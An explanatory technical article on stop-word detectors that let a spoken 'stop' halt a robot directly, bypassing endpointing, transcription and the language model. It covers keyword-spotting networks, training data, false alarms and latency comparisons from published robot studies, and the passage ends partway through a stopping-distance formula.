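# Stop-word detectors that halt a robot without its language model

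## What is a stop-word detector, and what does it bypass?

A stop-word detector is a small speech-recognition program that runs on the robot, checks the microphone signal for one or a few words such as "stop", and halts the robot's motion when it finds one. Engineers add these detectors to robots that use a large language model to process ordinary spoken requests. The model can interpret "bring me the blue cup", but speech goes through several stages of processing before the motors respond, and a person who wants the robot to stop may not have time to wait for all of them.

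A wheelchair user with little movement in their arms might ask a robot arm mounted on the chair for a drink. If the arm brings the cup towards their face too high, the user says "stop". Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built an arm of this kind in *VoiceGuard*, and they note that it moves towards the user's body when the user often has no physical way to intervene. The user's voice may be their only way to stop it.

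What happens to the word next depends on which of two routes it takes.

- **Model path:** microphone → endpointing → transcription → language model → action model → motion controller
- **Fast path:** microphone → stop-word detector → motion controller

### The model path, stage by stage

The microphone produces a continuous stream of numbers with no markers for where a request begins or ends, so the system must first decide when the speaker has finished, which is called endpointing. The simplest method uses voice activity detection (software that classifies each moment of audio as speech or not speech) and treats a long enough silence as the end of the turn. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, describes this method in OpenAI's Realtime API, where developers can adjust how long the silence must last. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey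 of the field, reports that some newer endpointers also use the meaning of the words to judge whether the sentence sounds complete.

Either way, the later stages wait for the endpoint. *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue* (Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes the common modular design for spoken dialogue, in which the endpoint triggers the completion of the transcript, then the language model's reply, then the synthetic voice. Waiting is reasonable in a conversation, but when a person has said "stop" and has nothing to add, the system still spends time making sure that nothing more is coming.

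Transcription turns the audio into text. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical example on a Universal Robots industrial arm. The software captures live audio, submits it to a commercial transcription service and polls for the result. The service extracts acoustic features, matches them to speech sounds, and chooses the text based on which word sequences are likely. The arm originally acted after three seconds of silence, but its endpointing now relies on the word "execute" at the end of an instruction. Xiao and Cossovich skip transcription and send raw audio to a language model that accepts it directly, partly to avoid transcription errors on short commands.

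The language model then works out what the user wants. On the arm that Sangchai and colleagues built, it either writes a sequence of sub-tasks or translates the request into a formal planning problem for a conventional solver. The user can review the plan before the arm moves. These steps suit a request that has an object, a destination and several possible readings. "Stop" has none of these, and having to review a plan before the robot halts would defeat the purpose of the command.

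Next comes the action model, which on many recent robots is a vision-language-action model: a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. SmolVLA, a compact one that Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, released for low-cost hardware, has two parts. A vision-language model processes the images, the instruction and the current state of the robot's joints. A second network, the "action expert", converts the result into a chunk of actions, written

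A_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+n}),

where each a is one low-level command and n is much greater than 1. The commands go into a queue. Typically the robot works through the entire chunk before the model receives a new camera image, and in between it moves without looking. Shukor and colleagues offer an alternative in which the robot requests the next chunk before the queue runs dry, which removes the pauses but still leaves commands in the queue.

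This queue matters for stopping because the robot's next stretch of motion is already a list of commands by the time the user speaks. If "stop" reaches the action model only as a new instruction, it changes what the model will produce next but not the commands already queued. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models and systems, says of buffers in general that longer ones tolerate delays but "can prolong outdated behavior", and it lists cancellation among the functions a robot's runtime software needs.

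The motion controller is the last stage before the motors. It turns commands into joint movements, and depending on the robot it may also plan the path, avoid collisions and enforce limits on speed or reach. A halt has to take effect here, however it reaches the controller. It should presumably also clear any queued commands, since an arm could otherwise resume them once somebody releases it.

### The fast path

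On the fast path, the same microphone feeds the stop-word detector, a small neural network that repeatedly evaluates the latest stretch of audio. Each evaluation produces a detector score between 0 and 1 for the word "stop". When the score rises above a threshold chosen by the designer, the software sends a halt command to the motion controller. Some detectors also require the score to stay high for a moment.

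The detector bypasses endpointing, transcription, the language model and the action model. Garai and Samui (2025), in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, explain that such systems can respond sooner than full speech recognition because they don't need to know whether the sentence is over. The detector usually bypasses the network connection too, which matters as much for reliability as for speed, because a stop that depends on a cloud service fails when the connection does. For similar reasons, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, run the recogniser for their pine-pruning drones on the drone's own computer, and its output drives the flight controller directly. Recognising the operator's commands on a ground station would have put a radio link and its delay between the operator and the safety-critical "stop".

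Even when a stop command bypasses the language model, it still depends on a working microphone, a detector that has not crashed and a controller that executes it, and the arm still takes time to slow down.

The bypass also has a drawback, because it skips the stages that work out what a person meant. Xu and colleagues separate two decisions in a voice system: whether the speaker seems to have finished, and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. The path through the language model can include both. A stop-word detector skips the first and reduces the second to comparing a score with a threshold, so it can halt the robot when someone says "Don't stop" or when a caregiver mentions the bus stop.

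### Keyword spotting and its errors

A stop-word detector uses keyword spotting, which means detecting a small fixed set of words in continuous audio without transcribing the rest. López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021) treat it as a sub-problem of speech recognition in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, the standard overview, but in practice the task is much narrower. A speech recogniser has to choose among all the sentences a person might say, whereas the drone system of Lin and colleagues sorts each window of audio into one of twelve classes: ten command words, "unknown" for any other word, and "silence" for rotor noise without speech.

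A stop-word detector's narrower task is still difficult. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) introduced a widely used collection of recordings for training and testing keyword spotters. Warden notes that most of the input to such a program is silence or background noise, and that most of the speech is not meant for it. The program must ignore nearly everything for hours while running on a small processor and often on a battery. Warden included "stop" among ten words chosen as useful commands for robots and connected devices, which is one reason so many published keyword spotters can recognise it.

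Two errors matter for a robot. A missed stop occurs when a person asks the robot to stop and the system does not halt it. A false stop occurs when the robot halts although nobody asked it to. These are similar to the missed detections and false alarms that speech researchers count, but not quite the same, which causes problems when people apply figures from speech research to robots.

A detector can be right about whether its keyword was spoken and still miss a stop or cause a false one. If the user shouts "wait, wait!" a detector trained only on "stop" doesn't respond. By the usual measure this is not an error, since nobody said the keyword, but the arm keeps moving, so it is a missed stop. If the caregiver mentions the bus stop, the detector correctly finds its word and the arm freezes, which is a false stop. Some detection errors, in turn, don't affect stopping. López-Espejo and colleagues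 count a second detection of the same utterance as a false alarm. That would be a nuisance in a system that types out digits, but a second halt does nothing to an arm that is already still.

### Two similar names

In text processing, "stop word" has an older, unrelated meaning. It refers to words such as "the", "is" and "at", which search engines and other text software discard because they carry little meaning on their own.

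Stop words are easily confused with wake words because the technology for detecting them is nearly identical. A wake word, such as "Hey Google" or "Hey Siri", signals to a device that a request will follow. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, detects both kinds of word on one device. According to its *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025), the voice hardware has one small model for the wake phrase "Okay Nabu" and another for "Stop", and the software activates the "Stop" model only while a timer rings or a long announcement plays.

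A wake word starts a conversation, so a larger model analyzes the speech that follows, and a person whose wake word is missed can simply repeat it. A stop-word detector instead ends a motion, and no later component checks its decision. If it misses the word, the arm keeps moving while the person repeats it.

### Where keyword spotting came from

Researchers began to publish on keyword spotting in the late 1980s. Early systems used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for sequences, with one model for the keyword and a "filler" model for everything else. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, the first system to act directly on the word probabilities from a deep neural network appeared in 2014, and it was simpler and more accurate on small devices. Garai and Samui find that publications rose sharply after 2017, as voice assistants such as Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri spread. Most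 of what engineers know about small detectors therefore comes from using them to wake speakers and phones, and comparatively little comes from using them to stop machines.

### Four ways to halt the arm

A dedicated stop-word detector is the fast path described above, a keyword spotter wired to the motion controller. The pruning drone and the wheelchair arm each have one. On the wheelchair arm, "stop" and "pause" go straight to the arm's controller without a network trip or model call. Engineers normally fix the detector's vocabulary when they train it.

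A transcript search looks for "stop" in the speech recogniser's usual text output. Sangchai and colleagues do this on their industrial arm, which halts on "STOP" and moves again only when the user says "OKAY". They designed the command to skip the planning stages, but the arm still has to wait for the transcription service to return the text. Words such as "freeze" or "halt" can be added to the search list without new training.

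A model can also issue the halt itself. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a humanoid robot in which one copy of a vision-language-action model carries out the task while a second copy stands by for new speech. When the user asks the robot to stop, the standby copy generates a special output that the surrounding software treats as an order to halt. A model that interprets speech could in principle respond to phrasings missing from a stop-word list, but the robot can't halt until the model responds.

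A physical button needs no speech recognition. Stretch, a mobile robot with a single arm, has a run-stop button on its head. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home study in which a researcher or caregiver could use this button to stop the motors. Users who cannot reach the button depend on somebody else being in the room and paying attention.

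A robot can have more than one of these systems, and probably should. Choosing or combining them depends on four things: how much time passes between the word and the end of the motion, how often the system misses a stop, how often it halts the robot needlessly, given that it may be on all day in a noisy room, and what it does when a frightened person shouts something that isn't on its list. Improving one of these can worsen another. A lower threshold catches more quiet or mumbled stops but also causes more false halts triggered by the television, while a model that can understand "no, not there" needs time to process it.

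## How does a small detector recognise "stop" in live audio?

Several times a second, the detector converts the latest second of sound into a compact picture of frequencies over time, and its neural network scores that picture. The running example here is the pruning drone of Lin and colleagues, because they publish nearly every setting. They measured the detector's speed on the drone's own computer. They tested recognition on recordings, mostly of single words mixed with rotor noise, rather than on live commands to a drone in flight.

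### From sound to spectrogram

The microphone delivers 16,000 numbers a second. These are a poor basis for comparison because two recordings of the same word can differ in almost every number. The software therefore works out which frequencies are present at each moment.

It first cuts the audio into overlapping frames. Each frame on the drone is 30 milliseconds long, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. Zhang, Suda and colleagues (2017), in *Hello Edge*, an early study of keyword spotting on very small processors, give the number of frames as

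T = (L − l)/s + 1,

where L is the length of the audio, l the length of a frame and s the step between frames. For one second of audio, that is (1000 − 30)/10 + 1 = 98 frames.

For each frame, a Fourier transform measures the sound's energy at each frequency. The software adds up this energy in 40 bands spaced on the mel scale, which makes them narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm, so that saying the word louder shifts every value by the same amount. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 98 × 40 = 3,920 numbers that looks like a blurry greyscale image when plotted.

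"Stop" has a characteristic shape in this image. The "s" is a bright patch in the high bands, the "t" is a brief dark gap followed by a click, the vowel is a set of bright stripes lower down, and the "p" is another gap, sometimes followed by a puff of air. The detector needs little detail. López-Espejo and colleagues describe experiments in which storing each value in only two bits, which allows four levels of brightness, caused almost no loss of accuracy.

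Rotor noise covers much of this shape, so Lin and colleagues give the network a second grid that describes the noise. For each band, they take a low value (the 20th percentile) from the two seconds before the window, when usually nobody is speaking. They also tried subtracting this noise estimate from the spectrogram, which seems like a more natural approach but caused more false alarms. They attribute this to subtraction removing the loudness information that separates plain noise from a faint word. In both versions, the estimate is out of date for up to two seconds after the rotors change speed.

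### One score per word

Since "stop" can come at any moment, the detector evaluates overlapping windows. The drone's hop is 100 milliseconds, so at that interval the detector drops the ten oldest frames, adds ten new ones and runs the network again. A "stop" that lasts 400 milliseconds therefore lies entirely inside the one-second window for about six hops, which gives the network several chances to recognise it.

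The drone's network has one output for each of its twelve classes: the ten command words, "unknown" and "silence". In the standard design that Garai and Samui describe, a final step called softmax turns the network's raw outputs z into scores:

y_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The twelve scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 for "stop" leaves only 0.1 for the other eleven. Without the "unknown" and "silence" outputs, the network would have to divide the full 1 among the ten commands even when the sound was a cough.

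### From scores to a halt

Scores often fluctuate from one window to the next, so most detectors smooth them before acting. Lin and colleagues average the last three scores for each word. Their software triggers a command when this average exceeds 0.7 in two consecutive hops, then blocks the same word for one second.

Suppose that someone says "stop" and the network produces the scores below, which are invented for illustration.

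| Hop | Score for "stop" | Average of last three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.55 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.52 | below 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.81 | above 0.7 once |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | above 0.7 twice: the detector fires |

A detector that acted on the raw score would have fired at the third hop, 200 milliseconds earlier. Waiting prevents a brief error from halting the drone. If a noise produces a single score of 0.95 among scores of 0.10, the average never rises above 0.38.

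The one-second block prevents the software from counting one "stop" several times, which could otherwise happen because the word stays in the window after the detector fires and keeps the score high. *Max-Pooling Loss Training of Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2017) describes a wake-word detector with a similar lockout of 40 frames, which also saves computation. If somebody released the robot within that second and a person shouted "stop" again, the detector would presumably ignore the second shout. A designer could avoid this by lifting the block whenever the robot starts moving again.

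Other detectors use the same steps with different numbers. ESPHome's *Micro Wake Word*, which documents open-source software for small home devices, lists an average of five scores and a threshold of 0.97 for the wake phrase "Okay Nabu". It says that averaging fewer scores reduces the delay but may allow more false detections. Developers can also add a second small model that checks for any speech and blocks the detection if it finds none. This would suit a wake word better than a stop word, because the second model would block a real "stop" if it failed to detect the speech.

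Most published accuracy figures leave out this logic, because researchers usually test on one-second, single-word clips. Warden's 2018 baseline network labelled 88% of test clips correctly, but only 46% of the words in a continuous ten-minute recording. Garai and Samui report that results on clips and on continuous audio are strongly correlated, so clips are still useful for a first comparison of networks. Clips are a weaker guide to false alarms. Lin and colleagues found that several versions of their detector performed similarly on clips but differed sharply on hours of rotor noise.

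### What the network computes

The first deep keyword spotter, from 2014, used a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives every value from the layer before. This design doesn't take into account which points in a spectrogram are next to each other, so the network has to learn the same pattern separately for each position.

A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the spectrogram, and each filter uses the same weights everywhere. One filter might respond to the sudden start of a sound, another to a steady stripe. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, which the next layer processes. Garai and Samui found convolutional networks in about 44% of the systems they surveyed, more than any other type.

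**Depthwise-separable networks** need fewer weights because they split convolution into two steps. An ordinary filter combines all channels at once, so a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. The separable version first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel separately (576 weights), then mixes the channels at each point (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), for a total of 4,672 weights, about an eighth as many.

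Zhang and colleagues used layers of this size in the smallest of their three main networks. It occupied 39 kilobytes and identified 94.4% of test clips, while a fully connected network with twice the memory identified 84.6%. They also ran a keyword spotter on a cheap microcontroller ten times a second, with each evaluation taking about 12 milliseconds. This demonstration used the fully connected network, so the timing doesn't apply to the more accurate one.

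**Broadcasted residual networks** are what Lin and colleagues chose for their main results. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Broadcasted Residual Learning for Efficient Keyword Spotting*, introduced the design. "Residual" means that each block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. The full block computes

y = x + f₂(x) + BC(f₁(avgpool(f₂(x)))).

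Here x is a grid of frequencies over time. The function f₂ filters it along the frequency axis. Then "avgpool" averages over all frequencies, which leaves one row of values over time, and f₁ processes only that row. BC, for "broadcast", copies the row back to every frequency so the block can add it to the original grid.

The block reduces computation in f₁, which contains the computationally heavy mixing of channels. In the first blocks the grid has 20 frequency rows, so working on a single averaged row cuts the computation for that step by a factor of 20. The block keeps the detail that averaging would destroy, because x and f₂(x) bypass the average. Kim and colleagues' smallest network needed about half as many multiplications as an otherwise similar one that processed the full grid throughout (3.1 million against 5.9 million), and was nearly two percentage points more accurate.

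**Transformers** compare moments in time directly. Berg, O'Connor and Cruz (2021), in *Keyword Transformer*, treat each of the 98 time slices of the spectrogram as a unit, much as a language model treats a piece of a word, and add one extra unit to collect the result. From every unit the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which it stacks into matrices Q, K and V. It then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

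where d is the length of each query. The product QKᵀ measures how relevant each slice is to each other slice, and the network uses these weights to blend the values. The beginning of "stop" can thus influence how the network processes its end in a single step, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers or widely spaced filters to connect them. The price is 99 × 99 = 9,801 comparisons each time, and the network repeats the operation in twelve layers.

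All three papers report results on the first version of Warden's Speech Commands recordings, with the same twelve classes:

| Network family | Sizes tested | Clips identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Depthwise-separable (Zhang and colleagues) | 39 to 498 kilobytes | 94.4% to 95.4% |
| Broadcasted residual (Kim and colleagues) | 9,200 to 321,000 parameters | 96.6% to 98.0% |
| Transformer (Berg and colleagues) | 607,000 to 5.4 million parameters | 97.1% to 97.5% |

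The families overlap, since the broadcasted residual network also uses depthwise-separable filters, and differences in training account for some of the gaps. Still, the table suggests that extra size improves accuracy little for a dozen short words. The drone results support this. In rotor noise, Lin and colleagues' transformer, with 558,000 parameters, was less accurate than a broadcasted residual network with 57,000, even though they trained the transformer for more than twice as long as their other networks. Berg and colleagues point out that transformers generally need more training data, and a few thousand recordings per word may not be enough.

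The drone's computer can run any of these networks easily. On two processor cores, the 57,000-parameter network takes 2.6 milliseconds per hop and the 349,000-parameter one takes 8.0. The transformer takes 6.6, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide to speed. Preparing the spectrogram adds about half a millisecond. With the smallest network, the detector is busy 3% of the time.

### Training on examples of "stop"

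The network starts with random weights and learns from labelled examples. For each example, the training software calculates a loss of −log(y), where y is the network's score for the correct class, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A recording of "stop" that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 and so changes the weights much more.

A detector learns "stop" from recordings of the word, called positives. Warden's collection has 3,872 of them, out of 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 people. Volunteers read single words from a screen into a phone or laptop, and he asked them to be alone in a room with the door closed, for privacy. Software then trimmed each recording to its loudest second, which usually put the word in the middle. The detector therefore learns from people who were calm, close to the microphone and saying nothing else,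 while most people would sound different shouting at a robot arm.

Developers can also generate positive examples with speech synthesis. *Earshot wake word*, the documentation for a detector with 44,000 parameters, describes training it from scratch on twelve synthetic voices at four speaking rates, placed in simulated rooms and mixed with noise. Synthetic speech is easy to produce and covers words that nobody has collected recordings of, but it brings its own problems. *hey-claude*, which describes another home-made wake word, warns against using eleven voices for the positive examples and only three for the negative ones. The network can then learn to tell the voices apart instead of the phrases, so it does very well on the developer's own data but fails on real people.

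Next, the training software alters the recordings so that the network doesn't depend on ideal conditions. Lin and colleagues shift each word by up to 100 milliseconds, change its volume by up to 6 decibels and blank out random strips of the spectrogram. They also mix in rotor noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 20 decibels, but add none to a tenth of the words. The training noise comes from one drone and the test noise from another, which guards against the network simply memorising one drone's noise.

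Training can also influence when the score rises. Garai and Samui describe a method called max-pooling loss, in which the software picks the moment with the highest score in each positive example and trains on that moment alone. This tends to delay detection, because the network becomes more certain as more audio arrives. A newer version considers only moments i that satisfy

i − e ≤ t_l,

where e is the end of the keyword and t_l is the longest acceptable delay. A stop-word detector seems an obvious use for it, although the researchers developed it for voice assistants.

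### Why unfamiliar sounds cause false alarms

Training also needs negatives, which are examples of sounds that should not trigger the detector. Lin and colleagues trained one version of the drone's detector on clean speech without rotor noise. It identified 98% of clean words but also classified every clip of pure rotor noise as a command. After training with noise from the other drone, the same network made this mistake on about 4% of clips.

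Training penalises the network's mistakes only on the examples in the training set, so nothing fixes the scores for sounds that are unlike any of them. Softmax still makes the scores for the twelve classes add up to 1. If an unfamiliar sound shares a few features with "stop", such as a hiss followed by a thump, "stop" may receive most of that total. The high score then means only that "stop" fits better than the other eleven options. Even silence can cause false detections. The developer of *hey-claude* advises including it among the negative training examples, and describes a model that passed a 30-second test in silence but in a two-minute test produced false detections at a rate of 90 an hour.

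Other speech is harder to reject than noise. *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up* (2023) argues that keyword spotters usually treat ordinary speech and non-speech as equally distant from the keyword, although ordinary speech is much closer to it. The most useful negative examples are therefore words that sound like the keyword. For "Hey Earshot", the developer generated phrases ending in "-shot", such as "gunshot" and "worth a shot", with the same synthetic voices used for the positive examples.

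Warden included "tree" for the same reason, since it is easily confused with "three". But his list of 35 words has no "top", "shop", "step" or "stock", so a detector trained only on speech from this collection is not trained to distinguish "stop" from any of them. Anyone training a stop-word detector should probably add such words. When Lin and colleagues broadened their negative examples with everyday sounds and overlapping words, false alarms from bystanders and background sounds fell by roughly a quarter to a half for most versions.

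Negatives also affect which version of a network developers keep. *micro wake word*, the introduction to the open-source software behind ESPHome's detector, explains that the training program puts few false detections per hour of background sound ahead of accuracy. That suits a living-room speaker. An engineer who reuses the program for a robot would inherit this priority, but might prefer a detector that catches more stops, even if it halts the robot by mistake a little more often.

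### Why "stop" is a hard keyword

"Stop" has one syllable and four phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up a word. Picovoice, a company that sells wake-word software, recommends a variety of sounds and at least six phonemes, a minimum that "Hey Siri" just meets. A short word gives the network less to check, and changing one sound in it often produces another common word. People also often say "stop" in ordinary conversation, and more training on the word can't fix that problem.

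Picovoice's advice comes from a vendor, and the research on word length is mixed. *U2-KWS* (2023) supports the advice. Keywords with more characters generally scored better, which the paper attributes to short keywords causing more false alarms. *End-to-End User-Defined Keyword Spotting using Shifted Delta Coefficients* (2024) found the opposite trend for phrases. In the better of its two systems, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) rose from 5.4% for single words to 8.3% for four-word phrases. Both systems let the user choose the keywords, which is harder than detecting one fixed word. The number of words is also an imperfect measure of length, since a single word can be long.

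Word length is also correlated with how common a word is. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025) tried to separate their effects by comparing "walk", "surely" and "excellent", which have three, five and eight phonemes and occurred about equally often in the data. The researchers found no detectable difference, but they were detecting words from recordings of brain activity, so the result is weak evidence about detecting words from microphone audio.

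The developer of microWakeWord released an experimental "stop" model in October 2024. On recordings of dinner parties, it produced about one false detection per hour, while the project's models for longer wake phrases produced at most 0.2 per hour. Phrase length may not explain the whole gap, since the models also differ in size and training data. Because of the false detections, the developer warned users against leaving the "stop" model on all the time.

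Google Assistant gets around the problem much as Home Assistant does, by listening for "stop" only when it is likely to be a command. It responds to the word without a wake phrase while it is speaking, according to *New 'Stop' Command Silences Google Assistant Without 'Hey Google' Wake Word* (2022). A robot could similarly run its detector only while it moves. This would help a robot less than a smart speaker, because an arm that is helping someone cook or eat may be moving for much of an hour, with people talking around it. The designer also cannot choose a longer word, as one could for a wake phrase, because a frightened person will probably shout "stop" even if the manual recommends another word.

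## How long does it take from the spoken word to the halt?

The wheelchair arm stopped moving about 0.2 seconds after the speaker finished saying "stop". An industrial arm whose software searches a transcript for the word took 1.4 seconds. A command that goes through endpointing, transcription and a language model usually takes several seconds, although researchers have seldom timed that route with the word "stop". These figures are all called "latency", but they don't all measure the same thing.

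### Four quantities called latency

| Quantity | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | arrival of new audio | new detector scores | 3 ms (drone) |
| Decision delay | first high score | halt command | about 200 ms (drone) |
| Delay from the end of the word | end of "stop" | last motion | 210 ms (wheelchair arm) |
| Delay from the start of the word | start of "stop" | last motion | about 610 ms (wheelchair arm, calculated) |

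Of the four delays, only computing time is as short as a few milliseconds, so faster hardware would barely help. Lin and colleagues found that specialised graphics software halved the time their smaller network needed on the drone's computer, saving just over a millisecond per hop. With ordinary graphics software, the network ran more slowly than on the main processor, because starting a job took longer than running such a small network.

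The decision delay is much longer, about 200 milliseconds according to Lin and colleagues, because two successive hops must agree. Averaging the scores can lengthen it. If the score for "stop" jumped from 0 to 1 between two hops, the three-hop average would go 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, and the detector would fire 300 milliseconds after the first high score. In practice the score often starts to rise while the person is still speaking, which offsets some of the delay. Lin and colleagues call their figure "end-to-end", but it covers only the time up to the command to the flight controller, not the time the drone needs to slow down.

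The delay from the end of the word to the last motion is the best figure for comparing systems, because it includes the time the motors take to stop. For the person near the robot, the delay from the start of the word matters more, since the robot keeps moving while they speak. The two delays differ by the time it takes to say the word. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, estimated how long people had talked to a robot by assuming an average of 150 words per minute, or 0.4 seconds per word. That is a rough guide to "stop", because the word is shorter than most but a frightened person may draw it out.

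### The wheelchair arm

Xiao and Cossovich built their detector with openWakeWord, an open-source program for detecting wake words, and ran it on a laptop. It listens all the time, so a user can stop the robot without a wake phrase. A second detector listens for "Hey Rudi", and the laptop sends audio to the language model only after that detector is triggered. The halt command goes straight to the robot arm, a low-cost SO-101.

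In testing, the arm halted all 20 times it was told "stop" while approaching its target. The median delay from the end of the utterance to the last joint motion was 210 milliseconds. This includes the time taken by the detector, the laptop, the controller and the arm's deceleration, so it is a stricter measurement than the drone's 200 milliseconds.

The test was also small and run under easy conditions. A detector that missed one stop in seven would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 20 trials without a miss. The speakers were lab members, the arm ran trained routines over a fixed tray, and "stop" was the only word tested. Xiao and Cossovich report no test of stopping in background noise and no count of false stops. They give only the median time, so half of the stops took at least that long, and the slowest stops matter most for safety. They plan a study with wheelchair users,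 but it will look at how people phrase requests and respond to the system's questions, which may not tell us much about stopping.

The test shows that a complete fast path can work on cheap hardware. With an ordinary laptop and free software, a hobbyist arm halted in about the time the drone's detector takes to reach its two-hop decision. A larger arm carrying more weight would probably take longer to brake.

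### Searching a transcript for the word

The industrial arm that Sangchai and colleagues built halts when "STOP" appears in the text from its online transcription service. Halting the arm while it was moving took 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds on average, nearly seven times as long as on the wheelchair arm. The comparison is approximate because Sangchai and colleagues don't report the number of trials or exactly when timing started and stopped.

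Most of the difference probably comes from the transcription service, since the stop command skips the planner on both arms. The industrial arm's planner makes two language-model requests per step and takes about 7 seconds, so a "stop" that went through planning would arrive more than five seconds later. Sangchai and colleagues take the 1.41 seconds as evidence that a person can always override the robot in time. That seems too optimistic for an arm close to someone's body, because at half a metre per second the arm could travel up to 70 centimetres before halting.

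The arm then stays still until someone says "okay", which is a poor release word because people say it so often. Someone who stops the arm and then asks "okay, what went wrong?" could set it moving again. In the recognition test, three participants each said "stop" once and "okay" once. The system recognised all six words, but that is too small a sample to tell us much about reliability.

Transcript searches can be slower than this. Pineda and colleagues used one on a Franka arm that fetched pipes for people, with the colours of the pipes and the word "pipe" as keywords. They sent the audio to Google's transcription service in chunks of 2.6 seconds, and the service treated a transcript as final once a whole chunk was silent. If the chunks don't overlap, the final text arrives between 2.6 and 5.2 seconds after the word, because the chunk containing the word must end and a silent one must follow.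 To respond sooner, Pineda and colleagues also searched the partial transcripts that the service returns. This removes the wait for a silent chunk, but the delay still depends on when the service returns its first partial transcript.

Their software also stopped listening while it processed speech and while the robot talked, so that the robot's voice would not be mistaken for the user's. These pauses are harmless when someone is asking for a pipe, but the robot would not halt if a person said "stop" during one, however fast the rest of the system was.

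### Timings for the full model path

*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (Singh and Makhabel, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, from a simulation of MicroDuck, a two-legged robot 25 centimetres tall. Its voice-control software records until it detects 0.8 seconds of silence. Transcription then takes about 0.8 seconds with an online service or 1.2 seconds with a local model, and a small language model takes another 1.3 seconds on average to turn the text into walking speeds.

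The reported total is 2.6 seconds, but it includes only 0.5 seconds for recording, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.8-second silence timeout. With the full timeout, the total is 2.9 seconds. Stop commands spent only 0.1 seconds in the language-model stage, which suggests that the software has a shortcut for them. Counting the full timeout, a "stop" would take 1.7 seconds with online transcription and 2.1 seconds with local transcription before the robot begins to slow down. Almost all of that time is endpointing and transcription, so a faster language model would hardly help.

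More seriously, the control loop that Singh and Makhabel describe runs each command for a set time, three seconds by default, before the software starts listening again. A "stop" spoken halfway through a walk would apparently go unheard until the walk had ended.

Other researchers have timed the language model alone. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) reports average model response times of 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for two versions of a voice-controlled robot's software. In *Talk to Me, Jarvis*, Henel, Werner and colleagues (2026) report 1.39 seconds for a voice assistant that passes commands to a driverless racing car. They trained a small model to sort each request into one of 17 classes and ran it on a laptop, where it was faster and more accurate than the larger online models they had tried.

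"Stop" is one of the commands for the racing car. To give it, the operator first says "Hey Jarvis!" and the assistant answers "Hi!". The operator then says the command, the software transcribes it, the model classifies it, and the assistant asks the operator to confirm. A base station then runs its own checks and forwards the command over a mobile network. At an assumed 50 metres per second, the car would cover about 70 metres during the model's 1.39 seconds alone. The assistant already uses openWakeWord to detect its wake phrase, so Henel and colleagues could presumably add a second detector for "stop" without much work.

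The delay grows when the model has more to do. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models that choose actions for a humanoid robot and must check its camera, its battery and the distance to the nearest person before any movement. Three online models took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command, and the slowest 5% of responses took at least 8.5 to 13 seconds, depending on the model. The sensor readings were simulated and the commands were typed, so endpointing and transcription would add to these times.

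A small model on a local graphics card took only 1.26 seconds, but it broke the safety rules 156 times in five sessions, while the worst online model broke them 19 times. The delay also grows with the conversation, because the software sends the whole history with every request. In one early run without caching (reusing work on text the model has already processed), it rose from 17.6 seconds near the start to 85 seconds near the end. Bajrami and colleagues reduced the online models' median delays to between 3.7 and 4.5 seconds by sending only recent messages and a summary. A stop-word detector's delay doesn't grow with the conversation, because it processes the same amount of audio at every hop.

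The delay before a robot's spoken reply is a poor estimate of its stopping time. In *Conversations with Andrea* (2025), a humanlike museum robot began its answer a median of 5.43 seconds after the recording ended. But generating the mouth movements, which a halt doesn't require, took 2.65 seconds on average.

### A latency budget for both paths

No study has timed both paths on the same robot, so the budget below combines figures from several studies. It assumes an imaginary robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second, which is plausible indoors. The robot in *CALM* (2026), an experiment on when people stop an approaching robot, moved at 0.4 metres per second.

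| Stage | Fast path | Model path | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "stop" | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | assumed, from 150 words per minute |
| Waiting for silence | – | 0.80 s | setting on the simulated biped |
| Transcription | – | 0.80 s | reported for the simulated biped |
| Language model | – | 1.30 s | reported for the simulated biped, all commands |
| Computing the scores | 0.003 s | – | measured on the drone's computer |
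| Decision rule | 0.20 s | – | reported for the drone |
| Delivering the halt command | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | assumed |
| Braking | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | assumed |
| **Total from the end of the word** | **0.52 s** | **3.22 s** | calculated |
| **Total from the start of the word** | **0.92 s** | **3.62 s** | calculated |

To convert these times into distance, suppose that the robot keeps its full speed v until the brakes engage and then slows down evenly. The distance is then

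d = v × (t_delay + t_brake / 2),

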